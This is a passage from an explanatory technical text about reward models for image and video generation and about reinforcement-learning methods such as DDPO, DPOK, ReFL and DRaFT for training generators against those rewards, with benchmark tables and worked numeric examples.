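HPSv3's backbone is a vision-language model with about seven billion parameters. It reached 76.9% accuracy on Ma and colleagues' own test set, compared with 63.5% for CLIP trained under the same conditions. However, a two-billion-parameter version of the vision-language model was less accurate than CLIP on three of the four test sets.

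They also ran the older scorers on the test set from each project. The figures are percentages of pairs on which the scorer chose the same image as people did:

| Test set | Aesthetic predictor | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 57.4 | 65.1 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 66.8 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 56.8 | 61.1 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 72.8 |
| HPSv2 | 76.8 | 74.0 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 85.4 |
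| HPSv3 | 59.9 | 58.6 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 76.9 |

PickScore beats HPSv2 by nearly seven points on votes from PickScore's own users but trails it by 3.5 points on votes from HPSv2's labellers. HPSv3 comes first on every test, but its training data included examples from all four projects. The aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, beats ImageReward on the HPSv2 test. Many of the image pairs in that test must differ enough in general appearance that a scorer can do well without checking whether the images match the prompt.

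### The Arena reward model

As of October 2026, the largest of these efforts was the Arena reward model. Ban and colleagues trained it on the roughly 5 million filtered votes described earlier, which cover more than 100 generators. The voters write their own prompts, as in Pick-a-Pic, but they compare recent commercial and open generators.

The backbone is Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model nearly four times the size of HPSv3's backbone. Its input is the prompt and one image, followed by a special marker, and a single linear layer turns the network's internal state at that marker into a score. Training slightly varied each image's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue and added faint noise, to make the score depend less on such low-level details. Training used each vote once.

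Ban and colleagues then tested whether they had needed all these votes. They took copies of the reward model from earlier in its training, used each to train the generator FLUX.2-dev, and compared the resulting images with those of the original FLUX.2-dev. The trained generator's win rate over the original was 0.537 with a reward model trained on 10,000 pairs, 0.607 with 100,000, 0.611 with 500,000, and 0.642 with the full set, which they put at 5.6 million pairs for this test.

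The paper concludes that more preference data brings consistent gains. The evidence is good for the first step and weaker for the rest. A VLM judge, Google's Gemini-3.5-flash, decided the comparisons. The paper used a single random seed, so it is unclear how much the results would vary with repeated training. The 95% interval for the final figure runs from 0.617 to 0.666 and covers only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. The difference between 100,000 and 500,000 pairs is far too small to interpret. The last increase, of about three points for eleven times as many votes, may be real but could be partly luck. The same judge also chose the best of five saved copies of each generator on the prompts used for the reported score, which probably raises all the win rates a little.

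Because the smaller reward models were early copies from a single training run, they had received fewer weight updates as well as less data. Each update used about 1,000 pairs, so the model trained on 10,000 pairs had received only about ten updates. A developer with just 10,000 votes could train on them several times, adjust the learning rate, and perhaps get a better reward model. The experiment may therefore understate what a small dataset can do.

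In all four cases, the generator was also trained on rewards based on written checklists, which did not depend on the votes. Without the checklist rewards, the full Arena reward model produced a win rate of only 0.507. The votes seem to have helped mainly in combination with the checklists, and the results do not show how much 5 million votes would add to a different training setup.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs and usefulness in training

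Developers usually report a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, which are comparisons not used to fit the model. This accuracy is easy to measure, but a developer who plans to train a generator needs to know whether higher scores will lead to better images.

There is some evidence that reward models that predict human preferences more accurately also train better generators. Xu, Liu and colleagues compared ImageReward, PickScore and the first version of HPS, whose accuracies on ImageReward's test set were 65.1%, 62.8% and 60.8%. They then used each reward model to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 with their gradient method, ReFL. People preferred the trained generator's images to the original's in 58.4%, 56.9% and 52.9% of comparisons respectively. The order is the same, but the study compared only three reward models, and the human evaluation followed the same labelling scheme as ImageReward's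 own data. PickScore might have done better if its own users had judged the results.

The comparisons in a test set can also be easier than those the reward model faces during training. Many of the pairs used for HPSv2 and HPSv3 compare images from different generators, where one is often plainly better. During training, the reward model has to rank several images generated by one model from the same prompt, which tend to be closer in quality. A reward model could score 85% on the test by recognising weak generators and still be little better than chance at choosing between two good images of a lighthouse. A more relevant test would use pairs from the generator that the developer intends to train.

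A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but training also depends on their spacing. Suppose people prefer picture A to B and B to C. One reward model scores them 1.0, 0.9 and 0, and another scores them 1.0, 0.1 and 0. Both get every pair right. But a training method that compares each picture's score with the average makes pictures like B more likely with the first model, where the average is 0.63, and less likely with the second, where it is 0.37.

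Two reward models with 70% accuracy could behave very differently in training, depending on whether their errors are random or consistent. ImageReward was wrong on about a third of pairs, yet its average scores put six generators in the same order as human judges did, because many of its mistakes cancelled out over 1,000 images per generator. Training also combines many scores, so it can tolerate a good deal of random error, but it cannot average away a consistent bias. If a reward model slightly overrates saturated colour, each update can make the images a little more saturated. Ma and colleagues saw a similar effect without any training. When they repeatedly generated images and kept those with the highest PickScore, the colours became excessive.

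The result can also depend on which model judges the finished images. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev with the same checklists and either their own Arena reward model or PickScore. With Gemini as the judge, the generator trained with the Arena model had the higher win rate over the base, 0.642 to 0.581. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge, the generator trained with PickScore had the higher win rate, 0.611 to 0.561. These results do not establish that the Arena model was the better reward model for training, even though it had roughly nine times as many votes and a far larger backbone. People would have to compare the two generators' images directly to find out which they prefer.

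## Reward models for video

Suppose a video generator turns the lighthouse prompt into a five-second clip. Every frame might make a good picture, but the clip could still fail because the tower gains a window halfway through, the beam of light jumps backwards, or the waves slide past without changing shape. A person judging the clip has to check everything she would check in a still image, as well as how things move, whether they stay consistent throughout, and whether the movement looks physically possible.

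Small errors in single frames can compound, as Li and colleagues point out, so a fault that nobody notices in a short clip, such as a face that drifts slightly every second, may ruin a longer one. Improving one quality can also worsen another, since the safest way to keep a tower consistent is to let nothing move. In ByteDance's *Seedance 1.0*, experts compared leading generators and found Google's Veo 3 realistic but weaker in motion, and Kuaishou's Kling 2.1 strong in motion but worse at following prompts.

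Videos also take longer to judge than images, because a rater can take in two stills almost at once but has to play each clip, often more than once. Li and colleagues describe reliable labels for anything that unfolds over time as scarce and expensive, so developers often fall back on automatic measures that may be biased.

### What single frames miss

The least compute-intensive way to score a clip is to run an image reward model on several frames and average the results. This average ignores the order of the frames, so a shuffled clip gets the same score as the original. A good image held still for five seconds scores as well as the image alone. Training on this score therefore doesn't reward a generator for producing motion, and may penalize it if motion blurs a frame.

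Reward models for video take a series of frames as one input. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted VideoReward to pairwise votes in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, and He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fitted VideoScore2 to ratings in *VideoScore2*. Both models sample two frames per second, so they receive about ten of the 120 frames in a five-second clip at 24 frames per second and can miss a flicker that falls between samples. Liu and colleagues found that sampling at a constant interval gave much better judgements of motion than sampling a constant number of frames. With a constant number, the same walking pace would look faster in a longer clip, because more time passes between sampled frames.

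Video reward models can match human judgments better than models that score single frames, but they don't always. On 500 test clips, He and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.31 between human ratings and ImageReward's scores for sampled frames, compared with 0.60 for VideoScore2. ImageReward is an old model, though, and gives only one overall score. On a different test, in which people chose between two clips or called a tie, the image scorer Q-Insight matched people 54.1% of the time, compared with 51.5% for VideoScore2 and 59.7% for VideoReward. Much of what people react to in a clip must therefore be visible in its individual frames.

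### VideoReward: three votes on every pair

Liu and colleagues, several of whom work at Kuaishou, used 16,000 prompts to produce 108,000 clips from twelve generators. Each clip was three to six seconds long. The team then formed 182,000 pairs, each with clips from two different generators. Six of the generators predated OpenAI's announcement of Sora in early 2024, but the newer six supplied about four fifths of the clips in the comparisons.

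Three professional annotators watched each pair of clips and voted separately on three qualities, with ties allowed. Visual quality covers what a still would show, such as sharpness, detail and beauty. Motion quality covers stability between frames, natural movement and the amount of movement, so a nearly static clip should score badly. Text alignment covers agreement with the prompt, including any actions and camera movements it asks for. If the annotators disagreed, a reviewer decided. Playing every pair once takes about 500 hours, or 1,500 hours for three people, not counting time spent deciding.

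The annotators also rated each clip from one to five, so a model fitted to votes could be compared directly with one fitted to ratings. The model fitted to votes did better at every dataset size. On a later benchmark the difference was largest for motion, where the model fitted to votes agreed with people on 73.5% of pairs and the one fitted to ratings on 65.6%. Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage of votes to the fact that annotators could often still tell two clips apart after giving them the same rating.

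#### Adding ties to the Bradley–Terry model

The basic Bradley–Terry model has no place for a tie, so Liu and colleagues used an extension with three outcomes. If clips A and B have scores a and b, then

P(A preferred) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + θ·exp(b))

P(B preferred) = exp(b) / (exp(b) + θ·exp(a))

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)·exp(a)·exp(b) / [(exp(a) + θ·exp(b))·(exp(b) + θ·exp(a))]

The constant θ sets how readily people call a tie. At θ = 1 ties have zero probability and the basic model returns. Liu and colleagues chose θ = 5. (In their paper, the formula for A being preferred attaches θ to the wrong term. With the correction above, the three probabilities add up to one.)

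If two clips have equal scores, each has a one in six chance of winning, and the chance of a tie is two in three. Suppose the scores are instead 1.2 and 0.4, as for the two lighthouse pictures earlier. The basic model gave the first picture a 69% chance of winning. When ties are allowed, the first clip wins 31% of the time, the second wins 8% of the time, and they tie 61% of the time. If the gap between the scores is 3, the first clip's chance rises to 80%, with 19% for a tie and 1% for the second clip. The first clip is more likely to win than to tie only when the gap exceeds about 1.5.

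During fitting, a recorded tie pulls the scores of the two clips together. Without ties, the model often gave very different scores to clips that people had called equal. Adding ties raised accuracy on pairs with a clear winner only slightly, from 72.6% to 73.4%. When the test also included ties, accuracy on visual quality rose from 52.3% to 60.5%. In training, a large score gap between two clips that nobody can tell apart would push the generator towards a difference that people cannot see. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a method for faster video generation, uses the same formula and constant.

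Allowing ties does not solve the earlier problem of disagreement, because a pair that every annotator calls a tie and a pair that splits the annotators evenly both get a gap of zero.

#### Keeping the three scores apart

VideoReward's backbone is Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model. In such models, each position in the input can draw only on what came before it, so Liu and colleagues put the markers for visual quality and motion quality after the video but before the prompt, and the marker for text alignment after both. Each marker yields a score, as the single marker does in the Arena reward model. In the usual design, all the scores come from the end of the input, so the same clip can get a different visual score when the prompt changes.

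The separate markers raised accuracy on motion from 72.4% to 74.7%, but accuracy on visual quality fell slightly, from 76.3% to 75.7%. Their main benefit is probably that each score measures the quality it is named for.

A second experiment shows why separate scores are useful. Liu and colleagues used a related reward model to steer a generator while it removed noise, then used VideoReward to compare the steered clips with unsteered ones. When they steered equally for visual and motion quality and ignored the text, the steered clips won 93% of comparisons on motion but only 27% on text alignment. When they steered for text alone, the clips won 70% on text and 46% on motion. A developer with only an overall score would not know which qualities had improved and which had got worse.

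#### Accuracy on old and new clips

Liu and colleagues tested VideoReward against three other video scorers. VisionReward answers a list of yes-or-no questions about a clip and adds up the answers, LiFT writes out its scores with reasons, and VideoScore, from *VideoScore* (2024), predicts ratings. One benchmark, GenAI-Bench, has clips of about two seconds, mostly from early generators. The other, VideoGen-RewardBench, has 26,457 pairs of four- to six-second clips from twelve newer ones. The figures are percentages of pairs with a clear winner on which the scorer chose the same clip as people did:

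| Scorer | Older clips, overall | Newer clips, overall | Newer, visual | Newer, motion | Newer, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 71.7 | 50.2 | 47.7 | 51.1 | 50.3 |
| LiFT | 58.4 | 57.3 | 56.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |
| VisionReward | 72.4 | 67.6 | 59.0 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| VideoReward | 72.9 | 73.6 | 75.7 | 74.7 | 72.2 |

VideoScore was nearly the best scorer on older clips but did no better than chance on newer ones. It had presumably learned to recognise faults that early generators made often and newer ones make less often. A video reward model can thus become useless within a year or two, even if its labels were accurate when people gave them.

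However, the table probably overstates VideoReward's lead. Liu and colleagues made the newer benchmark and had annotators judge the same three qualities as in VideoReward's training data. For VideoScore and VisionReward, a general score had to stand in for each quality. On the older clips, the researchers used only VideoReward's text-alignment score, because the clips looked and moved so differently from its training data.

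### Seedance 1.0 and other ways to divide the labelling

ByteDance also split its reward, but into three separate models. The foundational reward model is a vision-language model that scores agreement with the prompt and structural stability, such as whether a body keeps its shape. The motion reward model penalises video artefacts and favours larger, livelier movement. The aesthetic reward model scores only keyframes, which are a few representative stills. ByteDance reasons that a video's beauty comes mainly from its keyframes, so an image scorer is good enough for this quality. Training maximised a combination of the three scores.

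ByteDance's labellers chose the best and worst clips on one quality at a time, and the best clip could not be inferior to the worst in any other respect. A clip with the best motion but the ugliest colours, for example, was not a valid choice. This rule keeps the model from learning about colour from a vote about motion. But it also removes the cases in which a person would have to give up one quality for another, so ByteDance cannot learn from the labels how much ugliness people would accept for better motion. Whoever weights the three rewards has to decide that. Liu and colleagues kept such pairs and collected a separate vote for each quality, but then gave the three scores equal weights, which no annotator had chosen.

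The labelled clips included output from several stages of ByteDance's own generator, which should keep the reward models' training data close to what the generator produces as it changes. ByteDance reports that the mixed sources helped its reward models generalise, but gives no figures. It also trained the generator and the reward models in alternating rounds and found this easier to control than updating the reward models continuously.

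In 2026, Xue and colleagues collected preferences on the aesthetics of videos and images and on how well each matched its text, and fitted a separate reward to each of these four criteria. None of the rewards is for motion alone, although they say motion quality is one of three aspects on which a video generator should be evaluated. For *GenRM-Flow* (2026), 40 trained annotators judged only motion. They compared clips from ten generators, including Kling 3.0, Sora and Seedance 1.0, and 84,597 pairs remained after the researchers removed those with low agreement and balanced the categories. An annotator who judges only motion is less likely to let attractive scenery affect her judgment of how someone walks.

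### VideoScore2 and ratings with reasons

For the original VideoScore, 20 expert raters scored 37,600 clips from eleven generators on five aspects: visual quality, consistency over time, amount of movement, agreement with the prompt and factual consistency. VideoScore2 uses three aspects: visual quality, which now includes consistency over time; agreement with the prompt; and consistency with physics and common sense. It drops the amount of movement because movement depends mostly on the prompt.

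Fifteen annotators rated 27,168 clips from more than 20 generators, scoring each quality from one to five and adding short comments such as "Low resolution, brightness is unstable". In two trials of 30 clips, all the annotators' ratings of visual quality were within one point of each other for 93% and 97% of clips. For physics and common sense, the figures were 83% and 80%. Agreement within one point is a lenient standard on a five-point scale, but the lower figures suggest that people find it harder to agree on physical plausibility than on appearance.

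He and colleagues then checked the ratings using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which received sampled frames and the annotators' comments, but not their ratings, and wrote a full explanation with its own scores. If Claude's score differed from the human one by no more than a point, they kept the human score. If it differed by two, they averaged the two scores. If any score differed by three or more, they had the clip scored again, up to three times, and discarded the clips that still failed. In a sample of 14,853 scores, Claude matched the human exactly 32% of the time and differed by two points 14% of the time. The labels are therefore mostly human, but a person's score was less likely to be kept if it differed strongly from Claude's.

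He and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model to write such an explanation before giving its scores. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, in which the model earned the full reward when all three scores matched the labels, less with each score that was off by one point, and nothing if any score was off by two or more.

On the 500 test clips, VideoScore2 gave exactly the right rating 44.4% of the time, compared with 38.4% for an updated version of VideoScore. The gain was 8.6 points on visual quality and 9.0 on agreement with the prompt, but only 0.2 on physics and common sense. He and colleagues acknowledge that their model still has trouble with physics.

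Before reinforcement learning, training with written explanations raised the model's accuracy at giving exact ratings from 32.2% to 39.8%, but lowered its accuracy at predicting which of two clips people preferred, from 54.7% to 50.8% on one test and from 58.6% to 52.4% on another. Training a generator depends more on ordering clips correctly than on giving exact ratings, so a developer might reasonably prefer the version without explanations. The explanations would still help a person who wants to check why a clip got a low score.

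VideoScore2's final scoring step also discards information. The model assigns a probability to each digit from 1 to 5, and the published formula multiplies the most probable digit by its share of the total probability. A clip with a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5 therefore scores 4 × 0.6, or 2.4. A clip with a 90% chance of a 3 and a 10% chance of a 2 scores 2.7 and ranks higher, even though both of its possible ratings are lower. A weighted average would give 4.4 and 2.9. If the code follows the published formula, VideoScore2 treats uncertainty about a clip as a sign of low quality. The finer scores still did much better than whole digits on one preference test, by 50.6% to 30.2%, presumably because whole digits produce so many ties.

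### What a distribution of scores keeps

A reward model that outputs only an average rating hides disagreement between viewers. Suppose four people rate the motion in two clips from one to five. All four give the first clip a 3. Two give the second a 1 and two give it a 5, perhaps because the camera swings so fast that it thrills some viewers and sickens others. Both clips average 3, but a model that predicts a distribution, meaning the chance of each rating, can distinguish them. A developer could then choose to avoid clips that many viewers hate, even if others love them. A joint distribution over several qualities can also show which combinations are likely, such as whether high scores for motion tend to come with low ones for appearance.

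*Aligning Human Sense* (Zhai, Cheng and colleagues, August 2026) proposed a reward model of this kind. It compares distributions by their Wasserstein distance, the least total movement of probability needed to turn one into the other. Turning four 3s into two 1s and two 5s requires moving every rating two points, so the distance is 2, even though both sets average 3.

The training data came from Video-Bench, a public collection of 8,799 clips from seven generators, with four independent ratings for each clip on each quality. Zhai and colleagues counted the ratings as consistent if all four agreed, or if only one differed, by no more than a point. By this standard, 29% of the clips they examined had inconsistent ratings for action and 43% for motion effects. They trained a scorer on the consistent clips and replaced the ratings of the other clips with its predictions.

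The reward model would therefore never receive the four human ratings of the clip with the swinging camera. Its training target for each clip is a single point, with one value per quality. The Wasserstein distance from a distribution to a single point measures how far the predicted scores lie from that point, and it is smallest when the prediction has no spread. So although the reward model outputs a distribution, its training includes nothing about how people disagreed and discourages it from predicting disagreement. To preserve the disagreement in the example, it would have to train on the four original ratings.

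Zhai and colleagues treat disagreement between raters as noise, and some of it surely is. They found poor-quality clips with high average ratings. If raters disagree about whether a runner has three legs, someone has made a mistake, and correcting it should help. But raters can disagree about whether fast camera movement is exciting without anyone being wrong. A rule based only on the spread of the ratings cannot distinguish these cases.

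The Wasserstein term improved the reward model's accuracy on motion slightly, from 68.3% to 71.7% with ties included and from 86.1% to 87.9% without them. The test set had 100 pairs, so the gains amount to about three pairs with ties and one or two without.

They also found that as they made the training data noisier, a model fitted to pairs lost accuracy faster than one fitted to separate ratings, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found. Label quality may explain the difference, since Liu and colleagues had three annotators per pair and a reviewer for disagreements. Pairwise votes may be the better choice only for a developer who can check labels that thoroughly.

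### Improvements that people saw

A more accurate reward model is useful if it leads to better videos, and only some of these projects asked people whether it did. Many rely on VBench, a set of automatic tests for qualities such as smooth motion and a consistent subject. The table separates the two kinds of evidence about generated clips:

| Project | Judged by people | Measured automatically |
|---|---|---|
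| VideoReward | The trained generator did better than the original | Large gains by VideoReward's own scores; VBench total from 83.2 to 83.4 |
| Seedance 1.0 | First in a public arena in June 2025, with an Elo rating of 1314 against 1253 for Veo 3 | All reward scores rose during training |
| VideoScore2 | No comparison of generated clips | Higher VBench scores when it chose the best of five clips |
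| Zhai and colleagues | No comparison of generated clips | Gains of 1.4 to 2.1 points on an average of seven measures, compared with a reward fitted to the raw ratings |

Liu and colleagues trained a generator with Flow-DPO, their version of Diffusion-DPO for flow matching, on pairs that VideoReward had labelled. When VideoReward was also the judge, the trained generator won 91% of comparisons on visual quality, 81% on motion and 68% on text alignment. These figures mostly show that the generator learned what VideoReward rewards. The human evaluation, in which two annotators judged each sample and a third settled disagreements, is better evidence that viewers would notice an improvement.

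People clearly liked Seedance 1.0, whose lead of 61 Elo points means winning about 59 of 100 comparisons. But voters compared whole systems that differ in data, architecture and size, so their votes cannot show how much the three reward models contributed. ByteDance's film directors and other experts also evaluated whole systems.

In tests by Zhai and colleagues, movement increased for all three generators they trained, but subject consistency fell for two. The automatic average doesn't show whether viewers would accept that tradeoff, because it adds the two scores together.

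Two other projects did ask people to judge the clips. *Human detectors are surprisingly powerful reward models* (2026) had raters choose the clip in which the people looked better, first to check the reward against human judgement and then to compare the trained generator with its rivals. *PhyMotion* (2026) trained a small generator with a reward based on how human bodies move in three dimensions. Annotators compared 1,487 pairs of clips and gave the trained generator the highest overall rating, ahead of a much larger model, Wan2.2 14B. Its automatic scores also rose on almost every outside measure, including by 5.7% on a test of physical common sense. The exception was the amount of movement, so the annotators may have preferred its clips partly because they were calmer.

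## Training a generator against a reward: DDPO and later methods

Once a reward model has scored a generator's images, training has to turn the scores into changes to the generator's weights. The goal is easy to write down. Let c be a prompt, x₀ an image that the generator makes from it, and r(x₀, c) the image's score. Training looks for the weights θ that make the expected score J as high as possible:

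J(θ) = E[ r(x₀, c) ], with c drawn from the training prompts and x₀ from p_θ(x₀ | c)

E is the average over all these draws. The last term, p_θ(x₀ | c), is the image's likelihood given the prompt (strictly, a probability density).

### Why an image's exact likelihood is out of reach

Reinforcement learning usually makes high-scoring outputs more likely by calculating how an output's likelihood changes with the model's weights. This is simple for a language model, because the likelihood of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. It is harder for a diffusion model, which starts from noise, x_T, and passes through x_(T−1), x_(T−2) and so on until it reaches the image x₀. Countless sequences can end in the same image, and the image's likelihood is the total over all of them. No program can compute that total exactly for arrays of many thousands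 of numbers. Pretraining does not need this total, because the denoising loss corresponds to a lower bound on the likelihood.

Reward-weighted regression (RWR) keeps this loss. The generator makes a large set of images, the reward model scores them, and the generator trains on them as it did on its pretraining data, but with more weight on images with higher scores. Black and colleagues tested a version in which an image's weight is proportional to exp(β·r), where r is the image's score and β controls how much the scores matter. They set β to 0.2, so an image that scores one point higher than another counts 22% more. A simpler version keeps the best tenth of the images for each prompt and weights them equally.

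RWR needs little new code, but its justification is weak. Weighting the exact log-likelihood by reward would approximately maximise the reward while keeping the generator near its previous version. RWR instead weights the denoising loss, which is only a bound on the log-likelihood, so Black and colleagues conclude that it optimises this objective "very approximately". RWR can also give bad images less weight, but it cannot push the generator away from them.

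### DDPO: each denoising step as an action

DDPO avoids the likelihood of the whole image by working with single steps. A standard diffusion sampler takes a mean from the network's prediction and adds a little random noise, so each step is a draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and a program can compute the exact likelihood of such a draw. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the parts are:

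- State: the prompt, the step number and the current noisy array x_t.
- Action: the next, slightly cleaner array x_(t−1).
- Policy: the generator, which gives every possible action a likelihood p_θ(x_(t−1) | x_t, c).
- Reward: r(x₀, c) for the finished image, and zero at every earlier step.

The total reward for a sequence is the score of its final image, so a policy that maximises reward also maximises J. Its gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, is

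∇J(θ) = E[ r(x₀, c) · Σ ∇ log p_θ(x_(t−1) | x_t, c) ]

where the sum runs over all the denoising steps. Each term in the sum is the change in weights that would make one step more likely, and the image's reward multiplies all of them. Statisticians call this the score-function estimator. The "score function" in the name is the term ∇ log p and has nothing to do with the reward model's score.

Suppose the array at one step is a single number. The policy's mean is 0, its variance is 1, and the sampler draws 0.5. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood of the draw is −(0.5 − mean)²/2, and its derivative with respect to the mean is 0.5 at the current mean. If the finished image receives a reward of +1, the estimated gradient is also 0.5, so an update with a learning rate of 0.2 moves the mean to 0.1, closer to the number drawn. A reward of −1 would have moved it to −0.1. In a real generator,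 the network outputs thousands of such means at once, and the program backpropagates the gradient for each of them to the network's weights.

If every reward were positive, every draw would pull the mean toward itself, and good images would differ from bad ones only in how strongly they pulled. Black and colleagues therefore subtract a running average for the prompt from each reward and divide by a running standard deviation. A positive result then means that the image scored higher than usual for its prompt. Every step behind an image still gets the same reward, even if some steps produced a good sky and others left out the beacon. DDPO relies on averaging over many images to separate the effects of good and bad steps.

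#### Importance ratios and clipping

This estimator is valid only for images from the generator's current weights, so each batch allows only one update. A second version of DDPO makes several updates from one batch by multiplying each step's term by an importance ratio. This ratio is the likelihood of the draw under the new weights divided by its likelihood under the weights that produced it. In the example, the likelihood of drawing 0.5 rises from 0.352 to 0.368 when the mean moves from 0 to 0.1, so the ratio is 1.046.

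The estimate becomes inaccurate if the weights have moved too far since the generator made the images. DDPO limits this with clipping, a technique from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A positively rewarded draw no longer contributes to the update once its ratio exceeds 1 + ε, and a negatively rewarded draw no longer contributes once its ratio falls below 1 − ε. Black and colleagues set ε to 0.0001, much smaller than is usual in reinforcement learning. In the one-number example, the mean would reach this limit after moving by 0.0002, so a ratio of 1.046 is far beyond it. Their program generated 256 images per round and used a different quarter of them for each of four updates.

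#### The comparison with reward-weighted regression

In 2023, Black and colleagues compared DDPO with RWR on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using animal names as prompts. In three separate tasks, they rewarded small JPEG files, large JPEG files, and high scores from LAION's aesthetic predictor. For the same number of scored images, DDPO reached a higher reward on all three tasks, and the version with importance ratios did slightly better than the one without. RWR improved, up to a point, when it alternated more often between generating and training, but its reward stayed below DDPO's.

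The size of DDPO's lead is uncertain. According to Clark, Vicol and colleagues (*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, 2023), the results in the original DDPO paper came from a buggy implementation. DDPO's developers gave them corrected figures, in which the aesthetic score reached 7.4 after 50,000 scored images. The generator and prompts are also dated, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest.

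Another of the 2023 experiments used the vision-language model LLaVA for its reward, and one of the prompts was "a dolphin riding a bike", which the original generator never drew correctly. DDPO, like any method of this kind, can only reinforce things that the generator sometimes does, and Black and colleagues think this prompt would probably never have improved if they had trained on it alone. It improved because the run also included easier prompts, and what the generator learned from them carried over.

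### DPOK and the KL penalty

DDPO's objective has no term that keeps the generator close to its starting point. At about the same time, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) independently developed a similar policy gradient in *DPOK* and added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained generator. They were concerned that a generator trained on reward alone would overfit to the reward model and lose some of its original skill.

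The natural penalty is the KL divergence between the two generators' distributions of finished images, but computing it would again require the likelihoods of whole images. Fan and colleagues prove that this divergence is never larger than the sum of the divergences at the individual denoising steps, so they penalise the sum. The sum can be larger because two generators may produce the same images through different intermediate steps. The penalty may therefore restrict the generator for differences that aren't visible in its images.

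At a single step, both generators have Gaussian policies with the same variance, and the divergence is the squared difference between their means divided by twice the variance. When the mean in the earlier example moves from 0 to 0.1, the cost is 0.1²/2, or 0.005. Moving twice as far costs four times as much. Training then maximises

α · reward − β · (sum of the divergences over all steps)

and the developer chooses α and β.

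Fan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward as the reward, using a separate run for each of four prompts, such as "Four wolves in the park". For comparison, they fine-tuned the same generator on 20,000 images it had generated before any fine-tuning, weighted by reward, which is essentially one round of RWR. Eight people compared the results and on average preferred DPOK's images for both quality and agreement with the prompt. Without the penalty, a run on "A green colored rabbit" produced some images with oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes.

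Another run used the prompt "Four roses", which is also a whiskey brand, and the original generator tended to draw whiskey. After training it drew flowers, and the average ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12. The reward model, which had learned from people's judgements, corrected an association that the generator had picked up from web data. The gains were smaller with many prompts at once; for 104 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, the average score rose from 0.22 to 0.55.

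It is less clear whether the penalty was necessary. Black and colleagues ran DDPO without one on the same four prompts and scored higher than DPOK's published results after the same number of scored images, but on the wolves prompt the aesthetic score had begun to fall by the 25,000th image. They also cite research suggesting that a KL penalty may achieve no more than stopping training early. To make the images they show, they hand-picked the last saved copy of each generator before it deteriorated.

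The two remedies require different work from people. In Baum and Laux's terms, setting and revising β is anticipatory, while choosing among saved copies afterwards is asynchronous. A program can also do part of the work of setting and revising β. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning*, used an automatic controller to adjust the penalty's strength during training.

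### ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp: using the reward's gradient

DDPO uses only the reward's numerical score. If the reward model is a neural network, a program can also calculate how that score would change if any pixel changed slightly. It can then pass this information backwards through the denoising steps to the generator's weights, which is called backpropagation.

The one-number example shows the advantage of using the reward's derivative. The mean is again 0, the variance 1 and the draw 0.5. Suppose the reward is −(x − 1)², which is highest at x = 1. The reward for the draw is −0.25, so DDPO's basic estimate of the gradient is −0.25 × 0.5 = −0.125, which would move the mean away from 1. The derivative of the reward at 0.5 is +1, which would move the mean towards 1. Both estimates average +2 over many draws, but DDPO's needs more than seven times as many draws for the same precision.

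These methods need a differentiable reward, meaning that a program can calculate how small changes to the image affect the score. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) points out that a person's preference is not differentiable, but a network that predicts it, such as ImageReward, is. The developer also needs access to the reward model's internals, so a commercial vision-language model that returns only text over the internet could supply rewards for DDPO but not for these methods.

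Fan and colleagues considered backpropagation for DPOK but rejected it because computing gradients through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory and can be numerically unstable. Three methods from 2023 address these problems in different ways.

#### ReFL

Xu, Liu and colleagues, who built ImageReward, noticed that a reward model can often judge an image before it is finished. At each of 40 denoising steps, they had the generator predict the clean image directly and scored the prediction. All the scores were low for the first 15 steps. Good images began to stand out over the next 15, and after step 30 the scores generally separated good images from bad ones.

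ReFL therefore runs the early steps without storing the information needed for gradients. It stops at a random step between 30 and 40, predicts the clean image from there, scores it, and backpropagates through that one step. When Xu, Liu and colleagues always used the last step, training was very unstable and the results were poor. To prevent rapid overfitting, ReFL alternates these updates with ordinary pretraining on captioned images. This serves a similar purpose to DPOK's penalty, but it keeps the generator close to real images instead of to its earlier version.

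#### DRaFT

Clark and colleagues at Google DeepMind backpropagated through all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4. To save memory, they stored only the input to each step and recalculated the rest when they needed it. They also trained only LoRA weights, which are small matrices added to a network whose original weights stay frozen.

Full backpropagation worked, but the gradients could grow out of control, and training improved when Clark and colleagues backpropagated through only the last few steps. Using the last step alone gave the best trade-off between reward and computation, although Xu, Liu and colleagues had found this unstable. Training only the LoRA weights may have helped, but the two set-ups also differ in other ways. Another version, DRaFT-LV, adds a little fresh noise to the finished image, removes it, and repeats this with different noise to get a steadier gradient. With two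 repetitions, it learned about twice as fast and used about 10% more computation.

DRaFT raised LAION aesthetic scores more than 200 times faster than DDPO. Clark and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning discards useful information when the reward's gradient is available. In this experiment, however, the generators eventually produced nearly identical high-scoring images, and raising a score faster is only useful if the score still tracks quality. Using the gradient from only the last denoising step is also probably better for improving texture and style than for adding a missing object, such as a beacon, because the early steps determine the layout.

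LoRA lets developers adjust a generator after training. They can scale down the added matrices to get a generator partway between the original and the trained one, so someone who thinks the new style goes too far can weaken it without another training run. They can also add together matrices trained on different rewards.

#### AlignProp

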